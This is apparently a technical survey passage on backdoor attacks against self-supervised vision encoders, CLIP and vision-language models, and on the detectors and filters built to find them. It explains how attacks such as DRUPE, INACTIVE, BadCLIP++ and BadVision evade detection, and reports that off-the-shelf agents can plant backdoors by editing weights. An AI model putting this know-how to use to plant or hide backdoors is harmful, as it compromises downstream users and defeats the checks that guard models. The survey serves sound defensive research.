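BadEncoder's first term gives all triggered images nearly the same representation, which makes the backdoor easier to find. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues tested an encoder backdoored with BadEncoder and found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between triggered images, compared with 0.27 between clean images. They also found that the triggered representations were about 14 times as far from a set of clean ones as two random sets of clean ones were from each other.

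Two detectors use these traces. Beatrix flags individual images whose representations have unusual statistics. DECREE checks the whole encoder by searching for a small pattern that gives many different images similar representations, and it reports a backdoor if it finds one.

Tao and colleagues designed an attack, DRUPE, to remove both traces. To reduce the distance, they add a penalty $d/\sigma$ to the objective, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions of triggered and clean representations and $\sigma$ is the spread of the clean ones. Without the division by $\sigma$, training could lower $d$ by squeezing all representations together, which would leave the triggered ones just as easy to tell apart from the clean ones.

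To reduce the concentration, DRUPE matches triggered images to many altered versions of the reference images instead of a few originals. Each triggered image only has to match the nearest version, and a penalty keeps triggered images from becoming too similar to one another. This is meant to spread them over the region that real pictures of the target would occupy.

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder and the WB attack. They adapted WB, which reduces only the distance, from work on classifiers. The similarity, distance and ASR in the next table are averages over nine combinations of training data and task. The detection results are for encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

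| | BadEncoder | WB attack | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between triggered images | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Distance from clean images ($d/\sigma$) | 12.27 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| ASR | 99.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Triggered images flagged by Beatrix | 98.7% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Encoders flagged by DECREE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Beatrix also flagged about 5% of clean images, so its 8% for DRUPE is little better than chance. The WB attack shows that the two traces are separate. Reducing the distance was enough to get most triggered images past Beatrix, but DECREE still detected every encoder because the images remained similar to one another.

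Tao and colleagues also considered a defender who knows how DRUPE works. Triggered images that match the same reference image may still be similar to one another, so DECREE could succeed if the defender happened to run it on images from one such group. When at least 80% of the test images came from one group, DECREE identified 9 of 10 backdoored encoders.

They estimate that, with 15 images and three reference images, the chance of picking such a set at random is about 2 in 10 million. But this estimate requires all 15 images to come from one group. If 12 are enough, as the 80% result suggests, the same reasoning gives a chance of roughly 1 in 1,200. That is still a small chance, but a defender could try many sets.

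DRUPE has some drawbacks for the attacker. On CLIP with zero-shot classification, its ASR was 91%, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. When users retrained the whole network for their task instead of only adding a classifier, ASR fell from 97% to 49%. But users of large encoders often lack the resources for such retraining, and zero-shot users do no training at all.

Later detectors have made some progress against DRUPE. On five classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) raised an existing method's detection accuracy from 4% to 60%. This method examines the downstream classifier rather than the encoder alone.

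### Making the trigger invisible

DRUPE hides the backdoor among the representations, but its trigger is still the white square that BadEncoder uses. The square covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image, so anyone who looks at the image can see it.

In *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), the trigger is instead a short string that a separate network hides in every image by changing the pixels slightly, much as a digital watermark does. The string is always the same, but the pixel changes differ from image to image and are hard for people to see. The attacker then trains the encoder with BadEncoder's three terms.

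Varying the trigger weakens defences that rely on a fixed pattern. One such defence, STRIP-Cl, lays other pictures over an incoming image and checks whether the classifier keeps giving the same label. With BadEncoder's white square the label often stays the same, which reveals the attack, but the overlaid pictures disrupt GhostEncoder's faint changes. On traffic signs, STRIP-Cl reduced BadEncoder's ASR from 99% to 15%, while GhostEncoder's stayed at 65%.

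GhostEncoder's success depends on the task, however. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, ASR was 97% on STL-10, 65% on traffic signs and 24% on house numbers. A classifier built on a clean encoder already assigned 21% of the triggered house numbers to the target, so the backdoor added only about three percentage points. Clean accuracy on traffic signs also fell from 82% to 65%, which a user might well notice. The attack preserved accuracy on only some of the tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe it as preserving accuracy.

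Other inconspicuous triggers do even worse. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried four of them with BadEncoder's training: a slight warping of the image, two photo filters and CTRL's frequency pattern. The triggers' average ASRs were between 11% and 29%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the triggers resembling the augmentations used in self-supervised training. An encoder learns to give an image and its recoloured version the same representation, so it also learns to ignore a trigger that slightly changes the colours.

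They prove a simple version of this claim. If an encoder gives all augmented versions of an image exactly the same representation, then no backdoor can use one of those augmentations as its trigger, because the representation of a triggered dog image would have to match those of both the untriggered image and the target. The theorem explains why such backdoors are hard to plant without disturbing the encoder's normal behaviour, but it doesn't rule them out in practice. Real encoders ignore augmentations only approximately, and an attacker who controls the weights can make them more sensitive to augmentations.

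Zhang and colleagues' own attack, INACTIVE, trains the encoder together with a network that produces the trigger. The objective favours triggers whose colours differ from those that augmentation produces, but penalises visible changes to the image. It also includes terms like BadEncoder's and a penalty on the difference between the feature distributions of triggered and clean images. The attacker needs to know which augmentations the developer used.

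Across six combinations of training data and task, INACTIVE's average ASR was 99.1%, and accuracy was almost the same as with a clean encoder. On Google's ImageNet encoder, the average ASR was 98.7%. Beatrix flagged none of 500 triggered images for one encoder and 5 for another, compared with 499 and 458 for BadEncoder. DECREE also missed the backdoor in all six combinations.

The results for hidden messages are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues tested ISSBA, the method on which Wang and colleagues based their trigger, on Google's encoder and found an ASR of only 10% on STL-10, compared with GhostEncoder's 97%. The two groups used different encoders and image sizes, and Wang and colleagues trained a stronger watermark for STL-10. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither group tested them separately.

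### CLIP and vision-language models

Many users fine-tune CLIP, and fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe BadCLIP as an attack that optimises its trigger specifically for CLIP and balances strength against visibility. They also report that BadCLIP exposed limitations of CleanCLIP, a defence that removes backdoors by fine-tuning CLIP on clean data.

Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (2026), is designed mainly to survive such treatment. The attack uses a small trigger resembling a QR code and restricts how the encoder's weights and representations change during training. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, clean fine-tuning moves the weights in a similar direction to the changes that plant the backdoor. Fine-tuning then does little to remove the backdoor. With triggers in 0.3% of the training data, the attack had an almost perfect ASR against nineteen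 defences, without reducing clean accuracy.

Many systems that answer questions about pictures contain a self-supervised encoder, which supplies representations to a language model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) shows that an attacker can control such a system by changing only its encoder. In the paper's attack, BadVision, an image containing the trigger makes the language model describe something the attacker has chosen.

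BadVision succeeded more than 99% of the time. It caused a 77.6% relative error in the systems' image understanding across eight benchmarks, and existing detectors were ineffective against it. The language model may base a whole answer on an image it was never given, so the consequences go beyond a wrong class label.

Planting backdoors may also be getting easier. *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026) reports that off-the-shelf AI agents can plant them in vision-language models by editing the weights, without training.

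### A backdoor that waits for the user

The attacks on encoders described so far are active as soon as the attacker publishes the encoder, so a defender who found the trigger could test it immediately. The backdoor in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) stays dormant until the user adapts the network by visual prompt learning.

In visual prompt learning, the user keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a pattern of pixels, called a prompt, to add to every image. For example, the prompt might be a border that lets a network trained on ImageNet sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. BadBone's backdoor works only when an image contains both the prompt and the trigger.

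To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to anticipate what the user will do. The attacker repeatedly learns a prompt, as the user would, and then trains the network so that images with both the prompt and the trigger get the target label. The training also preserves the network's labels for ordinary ImageNet images and for clean images with the prompt.

After prompt learning, ASR on CIFAR-10 was close to 99% for the two larger networks. Without a prompt, ASR on ImageNet was 0.10%, the same as for a clean network and what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. A fairer baseline for the 99% is a clean network with a prompt on CIFAR-10, which already assigned about 12% of triggered images to the target.

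The main experiments used two ResNets and a larger network called BiT, all trained on labelled ImageNet images rather than by self-supervision. Yang and colleagues expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder with a different training loss, but leave this to future work. BadBone is therefore evidence that a backdoor can stay inactive until a model is adapted in a particular way, but not yet evidence that this is possible in a self-supervised encoder.

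Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on backdoored networks. Of the three that detect backdoors, Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six tested models as clean, while MNTD caught both BiT models but mostly missed the four ResNets. The other three try to remove backdoors. NAD left ASR at 99% in one ResNet-50, and D-BR ruined accuracy without removing the backdoor. CLP suppressed the attack but reduced accuracy from 78% to 52%.

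Dormancy can't explain all of these failures. Yang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the backdoor being inactive without a prompt, but they ran the three detectors on models that already had a prompt, where the trigger alone would have activated the backdoor. Dormancy better explains the failed attempts to remove the backdoor, which they made before adding a prompt.

BadBone also leaves some signs of tampering. The ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 72%, which a user could notice by comparing it with the published figure. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy with a prompt rose from 52% to 91% because the attacker had trained it on similar images, though a user might not find an improvement suspicious.

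The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user's task will be. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backdoor with photographs of faces and then used the network for CIFAR-10, ASR was still 79%, but clean accuracy was only 11.5%. The user must follow the attacker's scheme for matching the network's ImageNet classes to the new ones, too. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

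### What the attacks hide

Each attack removes something that an earlier defence relied on:

| Attack | Traces it hides |
|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
| DRUPE | Triggered representations that are far from clean ones or nearly identical to each other |
| GhostEncoder | A visible trigger, and a pattern common to all triggered images |
| INACTIVE | A visible trigger, and unusual representations |
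| BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ | A conspicuous trigger; BadCLIP++ also resists removal by fine-tuning |
| BadVision | The signals used by existing backdoor detectors |
| BadBone | Any response to the trigger before prompt learning |

The attacks on encoders all keep clean images close to their normal representations while moving triggered images towards the target. Only the encoder's behaviour on clean images can be made to look entirely normal. DRUPE can give a triggered image of a dog a representation that would be ordinary for a truck, so a defender who examines the vector alone may find nothing unusual. But the image still shows a dog, and the attack works only if the representation doesn't match what the image shows.

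## Why defences built for labelled classifiers fail on encoders

Researchers designed the best-known backdoor defences for classifiers trained on labelled images. Triggered images usually stand out in such a classifier. For example, the network may learn them unusually fast, or keep giving them the same label when other pictures are laid over them. The defences look for these differences, but some of the measurements they rely on can't be made in an encoder because it has no classes, and others give about the same result for triggered and clean images.

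### The same attack with and without labels

The main study of these problems is *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. Li and colleagues, who also developed CTRL, released it in 2023 and presented it at a security conference in 2024. They used the same method to plant backdoors in supervised classifiers and contrastive encoders, then tried the same defences on both.

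In both cases, the researchers poisoned 1% of the training data by adding a trigger to images of the target class. The triggers were a 5×5-pixel patch and CTRL's faint frequency pattern. They used ResNet-18s and adjusted the training length so that the supervised and contrastive models reached similar accuracy.

Supervised networks learned the poisoned images much faster than the clean ones, and the loss on poisoned images often fell almost to zero in the first few epochs. A trigger is easier to recognise than an object and is enough to predict the label. In contrastive training, the loss fell at about the same rate for poisoned and clean images. SimCLR and MoCo train the encoder to distinguish each image from all the others. A trigger shared by every poisoned image does not help distinguish those images from one another, so the encoder still has to learn what else is in them.

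In supervised networks, poisoned images also formed their own cluster in feature space, even though they had the same label as clean images of the target class. In contrastive encoders, they were mixed in with those clean images, which Li and colleagues call entanglement.

To measure it, they collected 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. They then took 1,000 other clean images of the target class and found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one in the collection. The entanglement ratio of a class $c$ is the average share of these neighbours that belong to $c$:

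$$\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } f(x) \text{ that belong to } c\big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image of the target class. If four of its ten nearest neighbours are clean target images and three are poisoned, it contributes 0.4 to the target's ratio and 0.3 to the poisoned images' ratio.

In contrastive encoders, the ratio for poisoned images was much higher than for an unrelated class, while in supervised networks it was no higher. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, the ratio for poisoned images was about 31%, roughly the same as for the target class.

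Removing the encoder's last layers weakens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. When Li and colleagues built a classifier on only the early layers of a SimCLR encoder, accuracy was 64.5% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 15%. As they restored the later layers, accuracy rose to 83% and ASR to 86%. The encoder seems to build up its response to the trigger along with its ability to recognise objects.

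### Why a stronger trigger can ruin the attack

Making the trigger stronger raised ASR until it levelled off near 100% in supervised training, but in contrastive training ASR rose and then collapsed. The next table shows ASR for square patches of different widths on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
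| 5 pixels | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The individual values are rough, since another run in the same paper gave 33% for SimCLR with a 5-pixel patch. But the rise and fall appears with all three methods and with the frequency trigger. The entanglement ratio rises and falls in the same way.

Li and colleagues explain that a poisoned image's trigger must link it to the other poisoned images, and its real content must link it to the target class. A trigger that is too weak doesn't link the poisoned images to each other, while one that is too strong hides the content that would connect the trigger with the target class.

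The mixture model in their earlier paper on CTRL fits this pattern. The term that moves the trigger towards the target is weighted by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the representation. This weight peaks at 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.9.

They also estimated the mutual information between the representations of an image with and without the trigger, which indicates how much of the original content survives. It fell to its lowest level in successful supervised attacks, but some remained in successful contrastive attacks. An attacker who poisons an encoder's training data therefore can't simply suppress the original content, and the content that remains makes poisoned images hard to tell from clean ones. This limit applies only to the training images, since CTRL works better with a stronger trigger at test time.

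### Measurements that need classes

Several classic defences need a set of classes before they can measure anything:

- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes a classifier assign any image to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, it reports a backdoor.
- STRIP, like its variant STRIP-Cl, lays other pictures over an incoming image and looks for a predicted label that hardly varies.
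- Activation clustering sorts the training images by label and splits each class into two clusters by their representations. A class that splits cleanly is suspect, and the smaller cluster is presumably the poison.
- SCAn also looks for two groups within a class, but uses a statistical model. It treats each representation as the sum of a part specific to the class and a variation common to all classes, which it estimates from clean images.

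An encoder outputs only a vector, so a defence has no predicted label to check for changes. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DECREE, points out that a scanner for classifiers can test each label in turn, but self-supervised learning provides no labels to test. The attacker's target could be anything a later user might want to recognise.

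Two other defences can run without classes. Anti-Backdoor Learning tracks how fast each image's training loss falls, and contrastive training also has a loss to track. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, assuming that the backdoor uses them.

To supply the classes that these defences need, Li and colleagues gave activation clustering the labels of the training images and ran Neural Cleanse and STRIP on a finished classifier built on the encoder. A lack of classes alone therefore can't explain the failures they found.

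### Differences that disappear

The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with the frequency trigger. The encoders were trained with SimCLR.

| Defence | What it relies on | Supervised | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The network learns poisoned images first | Finds 92.8% of them | Finds 2.4% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned images form a separate cluster | – | Misses the target class |
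| SCAn | The target class contains two distinct groups | 63.0% TPR at 0.5% FPR | 28.0% TPR at 0.5% FPR |
| Fine-pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images don't | ASR falls to zero | ASR falls only as accuracy does |
| Neural Cleanse | A small pattern sends any image to the target | Index of 1.47 (threshold 2) | Index of 0.72 |
| STRIP | The trigger outweighs other changes to the image | – | 1.1% TPR at 1% FPR |

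The difference between supervised and contrastive training is largest for Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the images whose loss falls fastest and then trains the network to forget them. In a test on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. When the defence isolated 1% of the data, it caught about 464 of the poisoned images under supervised training and about 12 under contrastive training. Isolating 20% of the data under contrastive training caught about 320, but the other 9,680 or so isolated images were clean.

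Activation clustering gave the true target class a lower score than some clean classes, so a defender relying on it would have suspected a clean class first. SCAn did better, but its result depends on the trigger. With the patch trigger, it detected 77% of triggered images at a 2% false positive rate, not far below the 86% it detected in the supervised network. The test also favoured SCAn, because half of the 10,000 images analysed carried the trigger.

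Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from the supervised model after cutting about 240 neurons, with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoder, attack success rate and accuracy fell at a similar pace, and removing the backdoor required pruning almost every neuron. This would be expected if the encoder uses the same neurons for the trigger and the target.

Part of the evidence from Neural Cleanse is weak because the defence missed the frequency trigger even in the supervised network. Its anomaly index, which measures how unusually small the smallest reconstructed pattern is, was below the detection threshold of 2. The patch trigger gives a fairer comparison, with an index of 4.57 in the supervised network and 1.09 in the contrastive one. Li and colleagues suggest that the heavy augmentation in contrastive training makes it hard to reconstruct a stable trigger.

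STRIP's failure on the contrastive encoder seems to have as much to do with the attack poisoning only target-class pictures as with the absence of labels. At a 1% false-positive rate, STRIP flagged about 1% of triggered images on that encoder, no better than chance. It flagged only 2.4% on a supervised network poisoned with the same patch images, but 30.6% when the supervised attack instead used relabelled pictures from every class. STRIP can also work on an encoder, as STRIP-Cl did against BadEncoder's white-square trigger.

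Backdoor defence via decoupling uses self-supervised training as protection. It first trains an encoder without labels, so that false labels can't influence it, then trains a classifier on top and discards the images the classifier is least sure about. Attacks on contrastive learning succeed in the first step. Li and colleagues found that the classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones, and that its confidence varied less on the poisoned images, so no threshold could separate the two.

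These defences can also fail on labelled classifiers. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked supervised classifiers with triggers that differ from image to image. On traffic signs, changing from a fixed trigger to a varying one cut F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 92.5% to 11.1% for activation clustering, from 96.2% to 36.9% for SCAn, and from 91.9% to 29.7% for STRIP. The varying triggers mixed the representations of triggered and clean images, so this entanglement isn't unique to contrastive learning.

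### Beatrix and the limits of entanglement

Beatrix, the detector that Ma and colleagues designed for these triggers, looks at how features occur together as well as at how strong they are. If $v$ is a matrix with one row for each feature and one column for each position in the image, Beatrix computes

$$G^p = \big(v^p (v^p)^\top\big)^{1/p}$$

for several powers $p$, where the powers apply to each entry separately. Each entry of this Gram matrix shows how strongly two features occur in the same places. Suppose that two features each have the value 1 at two of four positions. If they occur at the same two positions, their entry in $G^1$ is 2. If they occur at different positions, it is 0, although the average strength of each feature is the same in both cases.

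The defender computes these matrices for about 30 clean images per class and records the median and typical deviation of each entry. Beatrix then compares an incoming image with the class the network assigns to it, and flags the image if too many entries lie far outside the normal range. It therefore needs classes, labelled clean images and access to the network's internal features.

On the varying triggers, Beatrix detected at least 99% of triggered images, while STRIP detected less than a quarter. Ma and colleagues also tested Beatrix on two public encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor, applying it to the encoders' output vectors on a traffic-sign task. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 99.8% of triggered images for Google's ImageNet encoder and 100% for CLIP.

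These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, who studied poisoning and didn't test Beatrix. BadEncoder maps triggered images to a tight cluster far from clean ones, with little entanglement between the two. DRUPE removed this gap in 2024 and so evaded Beatrix.

Later tests on poisoned encoders cast doubt on the general claim that entanglement defeats detection. Tao and colleagues found that Beatrix caught 86% of triggered images and flagged 5% of clean ones on an encoder with Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. In their 2025 paper on Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues gave Beatrix clean images amounting to 5% of CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.91 against SSL-Backdoor and 0.99 against their own attack. Triggered images can evidently lie near the target class and still have unusual combinations of features.

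It is unclear whether this holds for larger images. Chen and colleagues reported no result for Beatrix on ImageNet-100, but two detectors designed for encoders, DECREE and DeDe, did much worse there than on CIFAR-10. Against Noisy Alignment, DECREE's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.31, which is worse than guessing, and DeDe's fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

### Testing the finished classifier

One objection is that most users do have labels. Someone who builds a traffic-sign classifier on an encoder has labels for the training images, and the result is an ordinary classifier that Neural Cleanse can scan. Several groups have tried this scan on classifiers built on encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

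| Test | Task | Is the target one of its classes? | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | House numbers | Yes | 2.18 |
| Feng and colleagues | STL-10 | No | 1.23 |
| Feng and colleagues | Traffic signs | No | 1.49 |
| Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | Traffic signs | Yes | 1.94 |
| Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | House numbers | Yes | 1.34 |
| Jia and colleagues (BadEncoder) | STL-10 | Yes | 1.25 |
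| Tao and colleagues (DRUPE) | Traffic signs | Yes | 1.84 |

Only the first result is above the threshold of 2. Feng and colleagues conclude that a scanner can find the backdoor if the task includes the attacker's target, but the other two groups' results show that scanning is unreliable even then. The two tests on house numbers had the same target, the digit one, but their results fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Differences in how the groups planted the backdoor or trained their classifiers may explain this.

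Feng and colleagues found the same pattern with ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons to see whether they control the label. It scored 1.00 on house numbers, above its threshold of 0.88, but only 0.44 and 0.36 on the two tasks without the target.

A missed backdoor can do harm even if the task doesn't include the attacker's target class. CTRL's backdoor, for example, disrupted tasks the attacker had not prepared for. Li and colleagues saw this again in their comparison, where the classifier put most triggered images in a single wrong class. The attacker had not chosen that class, but could still have used the trigger to make the classifier fail.

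MNTD, another way of testing the finished classifier, did no better. It trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains a further model to tell them apart. Jia and colleagues tried it on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers, and its accuracy was 50%. They suspect it failed because BadEncoder doesn't interfere with the training of the classifier. When they adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly, using 200 clean and 200 backdoored examples, its accuracy was 52%.

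More examples might help, but they take a long time to produce. According to Feng and colleagues, creating one backdoored contrastive encoder takes 48 hours, and MNTD requires 2,048 of them. One machine would need about 11 years to produce them all, and the defender would also need 2,048 clean encoders.

PatchGuard is designed to limit the influence of any small patch on the classifier's decision, and can prove for some images that no patch up to a given size will change a correct label. Against BadEncoder, it reduced the attack success rate to between 46% and 60%, but it could not provide this proof for any image in the three tasks. Jia and colleagues think the guarantee may be too pessimistic because it allows for a different patch on every image, whereas a backdoor uses the same one each time.

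Some users have no trained classifier to test. Feng and colleagues point out that this is true of zero-shot classification, which only compares an image with a list of sentences. The sentences define classes, so a user with the weights could in principle search for a pattern that favours each class, but would have to repeat the search whenever the list changed. Someone who uses an encoder to find similar pictures has no classes to search.

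### Using the density of triggered images

Li and colleagues also looked for defences better suited to contrastive learning. They noticed that triggered images lie much closer to one another than the images of any ordinary class do. This is compatible with entanglement, since a tight group can lie among the more scattered images of the target class.

One defence filters the training data by training an encoder on the poisoned data, computing a representation for every training image, removing the densest clusters and training again. Its results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on how many images the clustering method, DBSCAN, required to form a cluster.

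| Data poisoned | Minimum cluster size | Poison removed | Clean images removed | ASR after retraining | CA after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

A backdoor can still work when only a few poisoned images remain in the training data. In the last row, the filter left about 55 of 2,500 poisoned images, and ASR was about 60%. Another clustering method, OPTICS, removed 99.6% of the poisoned images and no clean ones when 1% of the data was poisoned, but it took an hour and a half instead of about ten seconds.

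For cases where filtering fails, Li and colleagues tried a pruning method called CLP. It uses the weights alone to estimate how strongly each channel can react to a change in its input, then removes channels whose sensitivity is more than $u$ standard deviations above their layer's average. With $u = 2.4$, the attack success rate fell to 14.3% and accuracy was 80.4%.

The choice of $u$ matters more for encoders than for supervised networks. Values between 2.2 and 3.0 worked for the encoder, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 for the supervised network. The researchers chose 2.4 by finding where accuracy starts to drop, which requires labelled images even though the pruning itself uses no data. Applying CLP after the filter reduced ASR from 43.8% to 12.6%, with an accuracy of 79.6%.

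The filter needs the training images and CLP needs the weights, so neither works for someone who only receives vectors from an encoder. Some later detectors, including *BackdoorIDS* and *DEFUSE* (both 2026), examine incoming images without relying on classes. Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS and two other test-time detectors performed well against DRUPE, the attack that Beatrix mostly misses, though their results varied against more complex attacks. Chen and colleagues designed DEFUSE for a defender who knows neither the training data nor how the attacker planted the backdoor.

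## Defences that need training data, weights or the trigger's form

Defences designed for encoders don't need labels, but they usually need training data or weights that many users don't have. Some search the training data for poisoned images, while others use the weights to find or weaken a backdoor. Several also assume the trigger is a small patch.

### Searching the training data for patches

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduces PatchSearch, a defence against SSL-Backdoor. PatchSearch finds poisoned images so that the developer can remove them and train again. It relies on the trigger patch covering little of the image (about 5% in the paper's tests) but having a large effect on the representation.

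To measure this effect, PatchSearch needs something like classes. It trains an encoder on the suspect images and sorts their representations into 1,000 clusters. Each image's cluster then serves as its pseudo-label, a substitute for the label a person would have given it. The search has four steps:

1. Pick two images from each cluster. In each image, use Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions that most affect a network's output, to cut out the patch that does most to place the image in its cluster.
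2. Paste the patch on 1,000 other images and count how many move to the cluster it came from. This count is the original image's poison score.
3. Drop the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores and repeat with the rest until none remain.
4. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 highest-scoring patches, and remove every training image that it flags.

A patch showing a dog's ear should move few other images into the dog's cluster, while a trigger should move many. Because the search concentrates on suspicious clusters, it scores only about 6% of the training images.

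On ImageNet-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned, PatchSearch found 98% of the poisoned images for a ResNet-18 encoder trained with BYOL. About 40% of the images it removed were clean, but these were fewer than 500 of the 127,000 training images. After retraining, ASR fell from 42% to 0.7%, and accuracy stayed at 66%.

A weak backdoor is harder to find. The attack on MoCo v2 reached an ASR of only 14%, and its effect was too small for PatchSearch to detect. Tejankar and colleagues had to find the poisoned images with a larger encoder that was easier to attack, then retrain the smaller one on the filtered data.

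PatchSearch also depends heavily on its final classifier. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2026 as a comparison for DEFUSE, their own detector. With 1% of the data poisoned by SSL-Backdoor, the search alone found 23% of the poisoned images and left ASR at 58%. Adding the classifier, which they trained with 10,000 clean images, raised detection to 98% and reduced ASR to 0.9%. But against Carlini and Terzis's backdoor in CLIP, PatchSearch found only 27% of the poisoned images even with the classifier, and ASR was still 93%.

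Developers can also make training itself more resistant with i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes pieces of other training images into each image. This discourages the encoder from relying on one small region. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests, it reduced the BYOL encoder's ASR from 42% to 7% without identifying any poisoned images. Pasting black squares or random noise instead had almost no effect.

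A fairer comparison also supports Saha and colleagues' observation that masked autoencoders are resistant. When Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned a MoCo v3 encoder with the same type of network, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 14%, compared with 2% for a masked autoencoder. The averages cover different sets of targets, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Training a detector with opposed losses

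*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. It needs the suspect training data and a small set of images known to be clean, which can be unlabelled. The tests used 1,000 clean images.

ASSET trains a detector network with $k$ outputs $f_1(x),\dots,f_k(x)$ and measures how much they vary around their mean $\bar f(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2$$

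For three outputs, this loss is 0 if they are 1, 1 and 1, and 2 if they are 3, 0 and 0. Training alternates between lowering the loss on the clean set and raising it on the suspect data. Most of the suspect images are clean, so the two steps roughly cancel out for clean images. Poisoned images occur only in the suspect data, so their loss rises.

The two steps don't separate poisoned images from clean ones well when poisoned images are rare or the backdoor takes a long time to learn. ASSET therefore uses a second, smaller network to choose the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. It then fits a normal distribution to the half of the images with the lowest losses and flags any image whose loss is very unlikely under that distribution. This assumes at least half the data is clean.

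On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, ASSET detected 97% of CTRL's poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.7% of clean ones. Removing the flagged images cut the attack success rate from 81% to 2.5%. Beatrix, the best of the five older detectors in the comparison, detected 73% of the poisoned images. In two patch attacks that barely worked, ASSET detected more than 90% of the poisoned images and each older detector found less than 10%.

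Its detector doesn't need the number of classes. TPR stayed between 93% and 97% as $k$ varied from 5 to 1,000, although FPR rose to 2.8% at $k = 1,000$.

The clean set is the hardest requirement to meet. Pan and colleagues took their clean images from the test set of the same dataset. Chen and colleagues argue that clean images from the same distribution are usually unavailable in practice, and a developer with a billion images collected from the web would have to choose a representative sample and make sure it contains no poisoned images. Pan and colleagues also did not study attacks on image-text training.

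An attacker who knows about ASSET can weaken it. In tests on labelled classifiers, Pan and colleagues added noise to poisoned images so that the detector would give them a low loss. For a simple patch trigger, the share of poisoned images that ASSET found fell from 99.5% to 61%, and the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering was 58%. Training the classifier to unlearn the images that ASSET found reduced ASR to 3% but cut accuracy from 94.5% to 89.4%. When the defender used a network architecture that the attacker had not prepared for, ASSET found at least 83% of the poisoned images in all seven attacks.

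### Looking for isolated images in CLIP's data

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that much simpler methods work on poisoned image-text data. They train CLIP on the suspect data and measure how isolated each image's representation is within a random batch. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from a representation $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, is

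$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If $d_k$ is 0.6 for an image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the image scores 2. An image in a region of even density scores about 1.

This appears to contradict Li and colleagues, who removed poisoned images by looking for unusually *dense* clusters. The difference is the number of poisoned images examined together. Li and colleagues clustered a whole dataset containing at least 500 poisoned images. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 1,024 that contains one poisoned image has a 90% chance of containing no others. That image's nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are far from it.

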